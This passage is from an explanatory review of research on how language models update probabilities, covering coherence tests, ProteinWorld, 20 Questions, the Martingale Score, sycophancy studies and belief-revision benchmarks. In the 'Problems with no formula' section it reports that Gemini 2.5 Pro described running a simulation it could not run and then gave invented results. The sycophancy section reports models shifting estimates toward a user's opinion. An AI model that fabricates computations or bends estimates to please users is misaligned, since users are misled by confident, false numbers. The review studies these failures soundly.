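For this they used forecasting questions about politics, markets and technology, and looked for Dutch books, the sets of bets that guarantee a loss. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that has no reasoning mode. Each model stated a single number between 0 and 1 for every question. There were 30 scenarios, ten for each of these rules:

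- The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not, which makes 123%.
- An event can't be more probable than another event that it implies. Gemini gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90% chance that it would close below $140.
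- Two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. Gemini gave 3% to at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and 10% to a death toll that "reached four figures".

When each question came in a separate chat, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions came one after another in the same chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Qwen's violations also fell markedly.

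The high rate across chats overstates how incoherent the models are. The researchers counted any difference, however small, as a violation, and they sampled answers with some randomness, so a model might have failed even if asked the identical question twice. The second rule was especially strict because each scenario had six thresholds and one reversal was enough to fail. In one pair of supposedly equivalent questions, one asked whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the other asked whether they would "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can temporarily block a rule without striking it down.

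The low rate within one chat is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because a model that has just written 35% can subtract that number from 100%. This shows that it can apply the rule, but not that 35% is a stable estimate. If a user asks about a risk in one chat and its complement in another, the model can't refer to its first answer, so the two probabilities may not add up to 100%. Filbry and colleagues needed only consistency within a chat for their main experiments, because they put the prior and all the evidence into the same prompt.

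### A protein problem worked by hand

Those experiments used an invented scientific task called ProteinWorld. Each world has eight proteins, eight measurable attributes and six possible experiments, all with made-up names and randomly generated numbers, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein, the distribution of every attribute for every protein, and the results of the experiments so far. The model has to state the probability of each protein.

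In the simple version, each experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute, which follows a bell curve for each protein. A smaller example from the study has four proteins, each with a prior of 25%. An experiment finds that an attribute called the Helix-Torsion Index is −1.466. The height of a protein's bell curve at that value is its likelihood:

| Protein | Mean | Variance | Likelihood of −1.466 | Correct posterior |
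|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.784 | 0.430 | 0.354 | 96.7% |
| Nebulase | 0.943 | 0.808 | 0.0122 | 3.3% |
| Thalassogen | 1.227 | 0.209 | 0.00000002 | about 0% |
| Cryovitin | −0.122 | 0.016 | about 0 | about 0% |

Cryovitin's mean is nearer to the measured value than Nebulase's, but its variance is so small that a value this far from the mean is almost impossible. Since the priors are equal, the posteriors are proportional to the likelihoods. The likelihood ratio of Xylocorein to Nebulase is 0.354/0.0122, or about 29, so Xylocorein's posterior probability is 96.7%.

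Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% for Xylocorein and 35.7% for Nebulase. It ranked the proteins correctly and ruled out the right two, but the KL divergence of its answer from the reference is

0.967 × ln(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033/0.357) = 0.395 − 0.079 = 0.32

The evidence should have shifted the log-odds between the two proteins by ln 29 = 3.4, but the model shifted them by 0.6, which is more than 80% too little. With reasoning switched on, the same model wrote out each bell-curve calculation and gave exactly 96.7% and 3.3%.

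The full experiment had 40 runs of up to six measurements each. Filbry and colleagues tested five open models without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B. All five models' probabilities drifted far from the reference posterior after a few measurements. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

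To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers compared each model with a Bayesian agent on the same task. In both cases, a program used the current probabilities to choose the experiment expected to be most informative. If a model updated its probabilities incorrectly after one experiment, the program could therefore choose a less useful next one. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian agent's.

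Three of the five models, the two Gemmas and Qwen 3.6, have a reasoning mode. With reasoning on, their KL divergence was close to zero regardless of how many measurements they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors and cases where a model ran out of reasoning tokens before finishing. Models often reached the right posterior and then used thousands more tokens rechecking it.

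### Twenty Questions

The other main task is a game of 20 Questions about animals, which supplies no likelihoods, unlike the protein task, which supplies them all. The model asks yes-or-no questions to identify one of 40 animals, though it may consider any animal. After each answer, it gives the probability that each animal on its current list fits all the answers so far, and the researchers rescale these probabilities to add up to 100%.

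No one knows the exact probability that the answer to "Does it swim?" is "yes" for a brown bear, so Filbry and colleagues built the reference from the model's own judgments of one question and one animal at a time. If a model gives the two answers received so far probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for a bear, the bear's weight should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if the model is wrong about bears.

Without reasoning, all five models again finished at least 30 points below the Bayesian agent, and the weaker ones almost never identified the animal. Reasoning reduced the divergence in all three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Some of this improvement may have come from measuring the probabilities differently. The researchers read token probabilities when models answered directly but asked models to state a number when they reasoned. In ProteinWorld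 the models stated numbers in both conditions, so the improvement there is better evidence that reasoning itself helps.

Filbry and colleagues also used the game to test BED-LLM, an earlier system designed on the assumption that models update badly. BED-LLM asks the model only narrow questions, such as how likely a "yes" would be for a given animal, and combines the answers outside the model. With a plain prompt that left the whole procedure to them, the three newer open models in reasoning mode identified animals as often as they did with BED-LLM, and sometimes more often.

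### Problems with no formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, some attributes depend on others in non-linear ways, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several attributes. Calculating a likelihood means averaging over every combination of attribute values that a protein could have, and no formula gives this average. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of attribute values for each protein, calculates how probable the observed results are for each set, and averages those probabilities. The reference posterior used 30,000 draws per protein.

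Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on this version. The table shows its answers to an example with four proteins, equal priors and two experimental results. The last row gives the KL divergences calculated from those answers.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
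| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |
| KL divergence | 1.07 | 4.9 | 0.001 | 0 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set the problem up correctly, noted that the problem had no exact solution and chose Monte Carlo simulation, which it had no way to run. According to the summary of its reasoning, it described drawing the samples anyway and then reported invented results. Its answer gave a probability of 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%. A user who saw only a correct description of the method and precise percentages would have no obvious reason to doubt the numbers.

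The researchers then told the model to reason about the distributions instead of simulating. This stopped the invention but led to a different error. One result favoured proteins with a positive value of a certain attribute. Luminase and Somatoplexin usually have negative values, so Gemini gave each a probability of zero, when together they should have had 42%. Later evidence cannot correct a zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by each new likelihood. The divergence of 4.9 in the table depends on the researchers' choice to replace zeros with one in a million before calculating it.

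When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million draws per protein, and its answers were within 1.4 percentage points of the reference for every protein. Across all runs, both the KL divergence and the gap to the Bayesian agent fell close to zero with code.

The invented simulation is documented only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may not generalise to other reasoning models. Given the same kind of problem, Gemma 4 31B correctly ruled out running code and used a numerical approximation. The evidence that code solves the problem also comes only from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

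### Arithmetic or judgment?

One could object that these experiments only test arithmetic. The ProteinWorld prompt states the prior and gives every mean and variance to four decimal places, so the model only has to recognise the right formula, put the numbers in and normalise. A patient's notes don't include the probability of each symptom under each disease, so a model would have to estimate it. If it judged the likelihood ratio in the earlier disease example to be 3 instead of 9, even correct code would turn a 1% prior into 2.9% instead of 8.3%.

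The objection is largely right about what the successes prove. Reasoning and code remove calculation errors, which were most of the errors that Filbry and colleagues found in the simple task. In the hard version, the model needs some judgment to work out which quantities depend on which, but the prompt still states all those relationships.

The objection is a much weaker excuse for the failures. A model that goes wrong when it has every number is unlikely to do better when it must also estimate them. Some real questions also supply the figures, as when a doctor enters a disease's prevalence and a test's accuracy. For those questions, the experiments suggest that immediate answers are unreliable and that it is much safer to use a model that can reason and run code.

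Other experiments do not give models the rule that generates the evidence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a set of labelled cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features, and asked for the probability of a positive outcome in a new case. The prompt did not mention that the true probability depended only on how many features were present. On problems with at most one feature, several frontier models with reasoning, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no errors that led to a loss. On problems with more features, mistakes in the stated probabilities became the main source of loss for these models.

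Some of those mistakes may reflect a reasonable assumption that it matters which features are present, not just how many. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the correct answers for the same cases under that assumption, the models' losses fell.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) showed models the inputs and outputs of a hidden program written in a language with five instructions. To find the reference posterior, they ran all 86 million valid programs up to 13 instructions long and gave shorter programs a higher prior probability. They tested 105 set-ups, with models ranging from 0.8 billion parameters to frontier systems.

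Models gave the correct output for up to 92% of queries, but their probabilities were far from the reference. In 45 of the 46 set-ups where token probabilities were available, the model's probabilities were further from the reference than those of a predictor that treats every next symbol as equally likely. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the reference. Additional examples also caused models to fail one previously solved task for every two they newly solved. The reference failed one for every nine it newly solved, and always solved the failed task again later.

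Ozelim and Zenil caution that the distance from the reference isn't evidence of irrationality, because the prompt never described the programming language or the prior. They say a test that discloses the full set-up is a necessary control, since it would separate errors in updating from differences in the prior.

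## Experiments that check a model against its own probabilities

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no reference posterior. For these, researchers use the coherence test described earlier, which compares a model's posterior with the posterior calculated from its own prior and likelihoods.

Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 40% chance of ending in a deal. It also says that one side has a 60% chance of making a concession at this stage if there will be a deal, and a 20% chance if there won't. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the odds of a deal from 2:3 to 2:1, so the model should answer 67% after learning of a concession. If it answers 85%, its four numbers are inconsistent, whatever the real chance of a deal. Many of the results are hard to interpret because the test doesn't show which of the four numbers is wrong.

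### Coherence in larger and smaller models

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* on open models with up to 15 billion parameters, which had been trained only to predict text and not to act as chatbots. In one example, a text about literary styles continues with "My favourite author is", and the probabilities that the model assigns to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" give the prior odds. Inserting a sentence about preferring social observers gives the posterior odds. For the likelihoods, the researchers put the author's name first and measured the probability of the words about social observers. They took each measurement in a separate run, without reasoning. In total they made 6,460 comparisons, using material written by GPT-4o.

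Their measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the update Bayes' rule requires and the one the model makes, both in log-odds. The table gives results for a smaller and a larger model from each family. The slope is the average change in the model's log-odds for each unit of change Bayes' rule requires, so it should be 1.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
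|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.6 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 64% / 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 64% / 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 / 8 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 74% / 75% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 / 10 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 70% / 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 / 14.8 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 74% / 76% |

Coherence in this sense rises with model size. Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it can't detect uniform under-updating. The slopes do show under-updating, since all of them are below one half.

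Random variation in a model's updates would lower the correlation but not, on average, the slope. Random error in the measured likelihoods would lower both, because it makes the required updates look more varied than they are. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the spread of the actual updates relative to that of the required ones, which for the largest Qwen model is 0.48/0.74, or 0.65. The likelihoods may also exaggerate the strength of the evidence, because a phrase's log-probability includes contributions from every word, some of which have more to do with style than with the author. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lowest where the evidence phrases were least probable, which fits this explanation.

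In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that their own results differ from these because Fluri's team measured the size of errors, which can penalise models that make confident predictions. If so, whether a larger model appears more coherent can depend on the measure used.

A model can also update coherently on one piece of evidence but become less coherent as evidence accumulates. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* applied the coefficient to repeated games, using both the probabilities a model stated and estimates of its beliefs taken from inside the network. The internal estimates were more coherent at first, but their coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of simple games and by turn 3 of a poker variant and a bluffing game.

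### Posteriors that predict worse than priors

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used a dataset that records whether each patient had diabetes, so they could check a model's probabilities against both each other and the actual diagnoses. They randomly split each patient's measurements, such as age, weight and blood glucose, into two groups. They gave a model the first group, asked whether the patient had diabetes, T or F, and took the token probability of T as the prior. They revealed the remaining measurements in the next message and took the new probability of T as the posterior. They also obtained the model's likelihoods for the second group of measurements, given that the patient did or did not have diabetes.

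The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is current. The models could output only one character, so they could not write out any reasoning. They had also tried asking the models to state a probability in words, but the models often refused to answer.

The average squared difference between the model's posterior and the one calculated from its other numbers was 0.06 for Llama and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. The square root of this average is 24 percentage points for Llama and 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst of the seven. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, so most of Gemini's answers could have been off by much less than 50 points. A model that matched the calculated posterior exactly three times in four and missed it by 100 points the fourth time would get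 the same score.

The smallest model was the most coherent here, which seems to contradict the finding that coherence rises with size. One possible reason is that a model whose probabilities stay near the middle of the range can't make squared errors as large as a confident model can.

The comparison with the actual diagnoses is more worrying. For every model except GPT-4o, the posterior the model stated had a worse Brier score than its prior, even though the model had more information about the patient. The stated posterior also scored worse than the one calculated from the model's own prior and likelihoods, so the likelihoods contained useful information that the stated posterior didn't reflect.

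A worse Brier score could come from overconfidence alone. If 40% of patients have diabetes, answering 40% for everyone scores 0.24. A model that answers 0% or 100% and is right about 70% of patients scores 0.30, even though, unlike the constant answer, it helps distinguish patients with diabetes from those without. Comparing the AUROC of the priors and posteriors would show whether the extra measurements also made the models' ranking of patients worse. Even if they didn't, overconfidence would mislead a doctor who reads the number as a risk. Pal and colleagues also studied whether models bet and defend their answers in line with their probabilities, which is separate from how they update.

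### When an incoherent answer predicts better

In the diabetes experiment, applying Bayes' rule to a model's own numbers usually improved its predictions. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) often found the opposite in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, which compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian updating.

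To measure how far an update departs from Bayes' rule, Chen and colleagues use an "information processing gap", which their summary defines as "the deviation from Bayes updates". The idea of treating an updating method as an information processing rule goes back to a 1988 analysis by Arnold Zellner, which *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) reviews. Zellner compared the information that goes into an update, from the prior and the likelihood, with the information that comes out. For a claim that is either true or false, if q is the probability after the update and p is the Bayesian posterior, the loss is

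q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In Zellner's framework, the information lost in an update is the KL divergence of the actual answer from the Bayesian one. This is zero only when the two match, so Bayes' rule is the only rule that loses no information. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* argues that this result depends on the chosen measure of information, and that updating rules could rank differently under another measure.

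A rule can lose information in this sense and still make better predictions if the likelihoods are wrong. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10%, and a patient has two symptoms that are each nine times as common with the disease as without it. A model that treats the symptoms as independent multiplies the two ratios to get 81. The odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, and the posterior is 90%. But if the symptoms usually occur together, the second adds little evidence. If the correct combined ratio is 13.5, the true probability is 60%.

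Now suppose that the model, when asked directly, moves its log-odds only half as far as its own likelihoods imply and answers 50%. Its information loss is 0.51, compared with zero for the coherent answer of 90%. Yet among patients like this one, 50% is more accurate on average, with a Brier score of 0.25 compared with 0.33 for 90%, because the model's under-updating roughly cancels its overestimate of the evidence.

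If the prior and the likelihoods were correct, no updating rule could have a better average Brier score than Bayes' rule. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified, meaning it is wrong about how evidence arises. But the models may instead have learned the right relationships from their training text and report them badly when asked for a likelihood. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it uses the likelihoods the models reported.

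This does not contradict the results of Pal and colleagues, because whether calculating the posterior improves a prediction depends on whether the elicited likelihoods or the model's direct update are worse. But making coherence the only goal would be a mistake. In the example with two symptoms, replacing the model's direct answer with a consistent one raises the stated risk from 50% to 90%, further from the true risk of 60%.

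### Predictable changes of belief

A test based on the martingale property, under which the expected change in a belief is zero, doesn't need any likelihoods. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a regression over many questions:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. If M is 0.10, a belief that starts at 90% rises by 8 percentage points more, on average, than one that starts at 10%. He et al. call a positive score "belief entrenchment", because beliefs then tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

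The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, debates about values from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.04 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for debates about values. Instructing models to consider that they might be wrong made almost no difference overall.

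GPT-4o, rather than the tested model, estimated the probabilities in this experiment. It estimated the probability of the answer before reading any of the tested model's reasoning, and again after each step. The prompt asked for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The score therefore measures how a model's reasoning changes a reader's beliefs, which matters to users but isn't quite the same as how the model updates its own. GPT-4o's estimates agreed fairly well with those of two human raters, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.88.

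Random error in the judge's estimates is unlikely to explain the positive scores. If the judge overestimates a prior by chance, its next estimate will tend to be lower, which creates a negative relationship between the prior and the change. If a tenth of the variance in measured priors were independent noise, a perfect Bayesian would score −0.10.

A harder problem is that the martingale property holds only for predictions made with the reasoner's own probabilities. An outside observer who knows more can predict how a Bayesian's beliefs will move. Suppose that claims a reasoner puts at 60% are true 62% of the time, and claims it puts at 40% are true 38% of the time. The reasoner then receives a signal that is right 80% of the time and applies Bayes' rule perfectly. A belief of 60% rises to 86% after a favourable signal and falls to 27% after an unfavourable one. The favourable signal comes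 57.2% of the time, so the average new belief is 60.7%. By symmetry, beliefs of 40% fall to an average of 39.3%. The slightly underconfident priors alone produce a Martingale Score of 0.07, about the same as the average of 0.075 that He and colleagues found without special instructions.

He and colleagues also found that, on forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, though they didn't show this for paper decisions. This supports using the score as a warning sign, but it doesn't establish that bad updating causes the inaccurate forecasts. Poor priors could produce both predictable changes and inaccurate forecasts. Checking the calibration of the priors first would help separate the two explanations.

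When models receive new data rather than just reasoning further, they may err in the opposite direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the Martingale Score to reasoning models that were choosing a series of experiments, and found that they overreacted to the results. It also measured excess movement, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no claim with probability p, movement can be measured as the squared change in p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). In the earlier example of an unknown coin, the probability that the coin is biased goes from 50% to 64.3% after heads and to 16.7% after tails. The average squared change is 0.048, and average uncertainty also falls by 0.048. If average movement is larger than the average fall in uncertainty, the reasoner is changing its beliefs more than what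 it learns can justify.

Noisy measurements could produce both signs of overreaction, because they make the Martingale Score negative and add movement. But noise should affect every step, and later updates in this study were closer to Bayesian than the first. This fits the interpretation in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* that the first results overwrote most of the models' prior beliefs.

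*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), a system that searches datasets for surprising findings, combines a model's answers from before and after it sees the evidence. This would limit the damage if the later answers didn't reflect the model's prior. The researchers asked GPT-4o 30 times whether a hypothesis was true, tested the hypothesis with code, and asked 30 more times with the result in the prompt. To get the posterior, they added the counts from both sets, plus one "true" and one "false" to start. If 29 of the first 30 answers are "true" but only 15 of the second 30 are, the posterior is (1 + 29 + 15)/62, or 73%. The second set alone would give 50%, as if the strong prior had no effect.

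This correction is crude because the number of samples determines the weight of the prior. With equal numbers of samples, the posterior always lies about halfway between the two sets of answers, however strong the evidence is. If the model had already combined its prior with the result correctly, pooling the answers would count the prior twice and leave the final figure too close to it.

### Separate chats, order and rounding

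A large gap between a prior from one chat and a posterior from another may show only that the two chats contained different information, as later work on the same system illustrates. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, noted that the system asked for each prior without mentioning its earlier discoveries, so a hypothesis that followed from them could still look surprising. When they gave GPT-5 mini the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its prior, the average number of surprising hypotheses fell from 85 to 53 out of 200.

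Even when a model is given the same information in separate chats, it has no record of what it said elsewhere, so its answers may reflect slightly different readings of the question. Filbry and colleagues found far more contradictions between chats than within one. Still, the same network produces all the answers, and a user who returns the next day has good reason to want them to agree. Asking an identical question in several new chats would show how much of an apparent inconsistency is variation between runs.

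The order of the questions matters when they are all asked in one chat. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of them had performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery. The models answered in a fixed format, without written reasoning, and their earlier answers stayed in the chat.

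Both models updated in the right direction and came close to the posterior that their other answers implied. In 99% to 100% of cases they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero, which makes 100% the only coherent posterior. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were exactly 100% when it gave the likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it gave them last. Writing down the likelihoods first made Claude more consistent, perhaps only because it could see them when it answered. GPT-4o was also sensitive to the order, and human subjects were less so.

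The "hypocrisy" in the title concerns a further task. The models first estimated probabilities in a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then judged a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had also performed surgery. Humans' median ratings of how intelligent, accurate, fair and just this was were 3 to 4 on scales from 1 to 7, while GPT-4o's median was 2 and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji see this as the models condemning someone for using base rates as they had just done themselves.

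The accuracy rating may have a simpler explanation, based on the models' own numbers. If nurses never perform surgery, anyone who has performed it must be a doctor, and the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors, so the person's statement is false. A model that assigned these probabilities could consistently rate the statement as inaccurate, but that alone wouldn't explain the harsh fairness ratings.

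Small likelihoods are a problem even when they aren't zero. Take a disease with a prior of 1% and a finding that 90% of patients with the disease have. If the model's estimate of how many healthy people also have the finding is 1%, its posterior should be 48%, but if the estimate is 2%, the posterior should be 31%. Rounding by one point can therefore create an apparent updating error of 17 points. Asking for rates per thousand people would reduce this problem, as would reporting how much the calculated posterior changes when each likelihood varies slightly.

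### A user's opinion as evidence

Checking a model against its own probabilities is particularly useful for studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user. If a user says "I believe they will reach a deal" and the model raises its estimate, the increase may be sycophancy, or the model may be treating the opinion as evidence. *BASIL*, by Atwell and colleagues, tries to separate the two by comparing three versions of a question. One gives only the evidence, another adds that a named third person believes the outcome will happen, and the last replaces that person with "I".

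Atwell and colleagues asked small open models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 directly for percentage probabilities about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The table shows the average change in log-odds when the prompt added a third person's opinion, and the further change when the prompt attributed that opinion to the user instead. The last column shows how that further change would alter a probability of 50%.

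| Model | Third person's opinion | Further change for the user | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Every model moved further when the opinion was the user's than when it was a third person's, but the difference was small for the two commercial models. About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift also occurred when the opinion was someone else's, so a test without the third-person version would have made the model look much more sycophantic. The third-person version is an imperfect control because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it.

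They also measured how far each posterior was from the one implied by the model's prior and likelihoods. Even without any opinion in the prompt, the typical error ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. The errors were about as large on average when they asked each question five times, so random variation between answers is probably not the main cause. A GPT model wrote most of the evidence, which may explain some of the error. Annotators rated 77% of a sample of this evidence as high quality for the conversation task and 92% for the moral one.

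Adding the user's opinion had little effect on the average error because two opposite changes largely cancelled out. For GPT-4o mini, the error rose by 10 points in cases where its posterior was already too high and its answer moved further towards the user's view, and fell by 10 points where the posterior had been too low. This pattern is almost inevitable, since raising every estimate worsens those that are too high and improves most of those that are too low. A sycophantic model can therefore appear more Bayesian by accident.

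Calibrating a model's priors can make its probabilities less coherent. Atwell and colleagues found this when they corrected only the models' priors to match real outcomes, because the posteriors still reflected the old priors. They fixed the problem by multiplying the posterior odds by the same factor as the prior odds. For instance, if a prior is corrected from 20% to 10%, its odds change from 1:4 to 1:9, a factor of 4/9, so a posterior of 50% becomes 31%. With both corrections, the models were more coherent than before.

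The main weakness of the error measure is that its reference posterior leaves out the opinion, so any response to the opinion can count as a mistake. Suppose a person would predict a deal 70% of the time when there will be one and 40% of the time when there won't. Their opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 1.75 and should raise the log-odds by 0.56. That is almost exactly the total shift of 0.55 in Llama 3.2 3B between the version with no opinion and the one with the user's. The shift is suspicious because the same opinion from a third person slightly lowered the model's estimate. That difference could still be reasonable if the user were, for example, a doctor who had examined the patient. To tell whether the shift is justified, researchers would also have to ask the model how likely this user would be to hold the opinion if it were true and if it were false.

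## Revising beliefs stated in words and forecasts of real events

People who give a chatbot a new fact often want to know only whether its earlier conclusion still stands. Researchers test this by adding or withdrawing a premise and checking whether the model keeps, drops or changes its answer. In other tests, they give models news about real events and compare the change in the models' forecasts with the change in human forecasts.

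### Rules for beliefs without probabilities

The main theory of how to revise beliefs stated in words is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*). Its postulates are rules that a rational revision should obey.

- Success means accepting the new information. After reading a notice that the meeting is in Room 6, the person believes that it is in Room 6.
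- Consistency means that the new beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the new information contradicts itself. The person stops believing that the meeting is in Room 4.
- Preservation means that information which contradicts no existing belief removes none. On learning that there will be coffee, the person still believes that Anna will chair.

Under another postulate, inclusion, every new belief must follow from the old beliefs and the new information together. For example, the notice is no reason to think that the date has changed too.

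*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests seven models, including the early-2025 reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on six postulates in 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven usually satisfied success and consistency, so they accepted the new information without contradicting themselves. But they changed more than they needed to, systematically violating inclusion and preservation, which the benchmark treats broadly as the stability of unrelated beliefs. Over a series of revisions, they also held on to retracted information. The reasoning models were better at a single revision, but their performance deteriorated faster than that of ordinary chat models over several.

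Repeated revision is difficult for AGM theory as well. *Belief Revision: A Critique* points out that the result of revising a set of beliefs depends on both the beliefs and how plausible the alternatives are. AGM revision produces a new set of beliefs but not the new ranking of alternatives needed for the next revision. AGM-Bench therefore uses additional postulates to judge repeated revision, so those judgments depend partly on accepting the postulates.

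In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) presented an earlier dataset, Belief-R, which tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when a new premise undermines it. For example, if Maria has an exam and always studies in the library when she has one, she will study there. Learning that she can do so only if the library is open makes that conclusion uncertain. The score is the average of a model's accuracy on cases where the conclusion should change and its accuracy on cases where it should stay, so a model that never revises its conclusions can't score above 50%. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and found that they generally struggled to revise appropriately.

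### Withdrawing a reason

Losing one reason for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. In the disease example, a positive test raises the probability from 1% to 8.3%. If the laboratory then withdraws the result because it mixed up two samples, the probability returns to 1%. Only a negative result would lower it to 0.1%. In AGM theory, "contraction" means removing a belief without accepting its opposite.

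*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested contraction on ten open models from 2024 and 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In some cases, candidate B had both priority and the highest score. The next message withdrew B's priority, but B was still the right choice because of its score. In other cases, another candidate had the highest score, so the answer had to change.

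The table shows average accuracy on this task, on a test of tracking changes in a story (bAbI), and on two tests of logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). In the last two columns, the models wrote a brief reason before answering.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
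| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that abandons its answer after any withdrawal will do well when the answer should change. In some of the written reasoning, models appeared to treat the candidate who had lost priority as ineligible and choose between the other two.

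Results also varied widely between models. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B kept the correct answer in 91% of the priority cases, while the larger Qwen3 14B did so in only 17%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in the "should stay" cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate.

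### Failing to update and failing to hold firm

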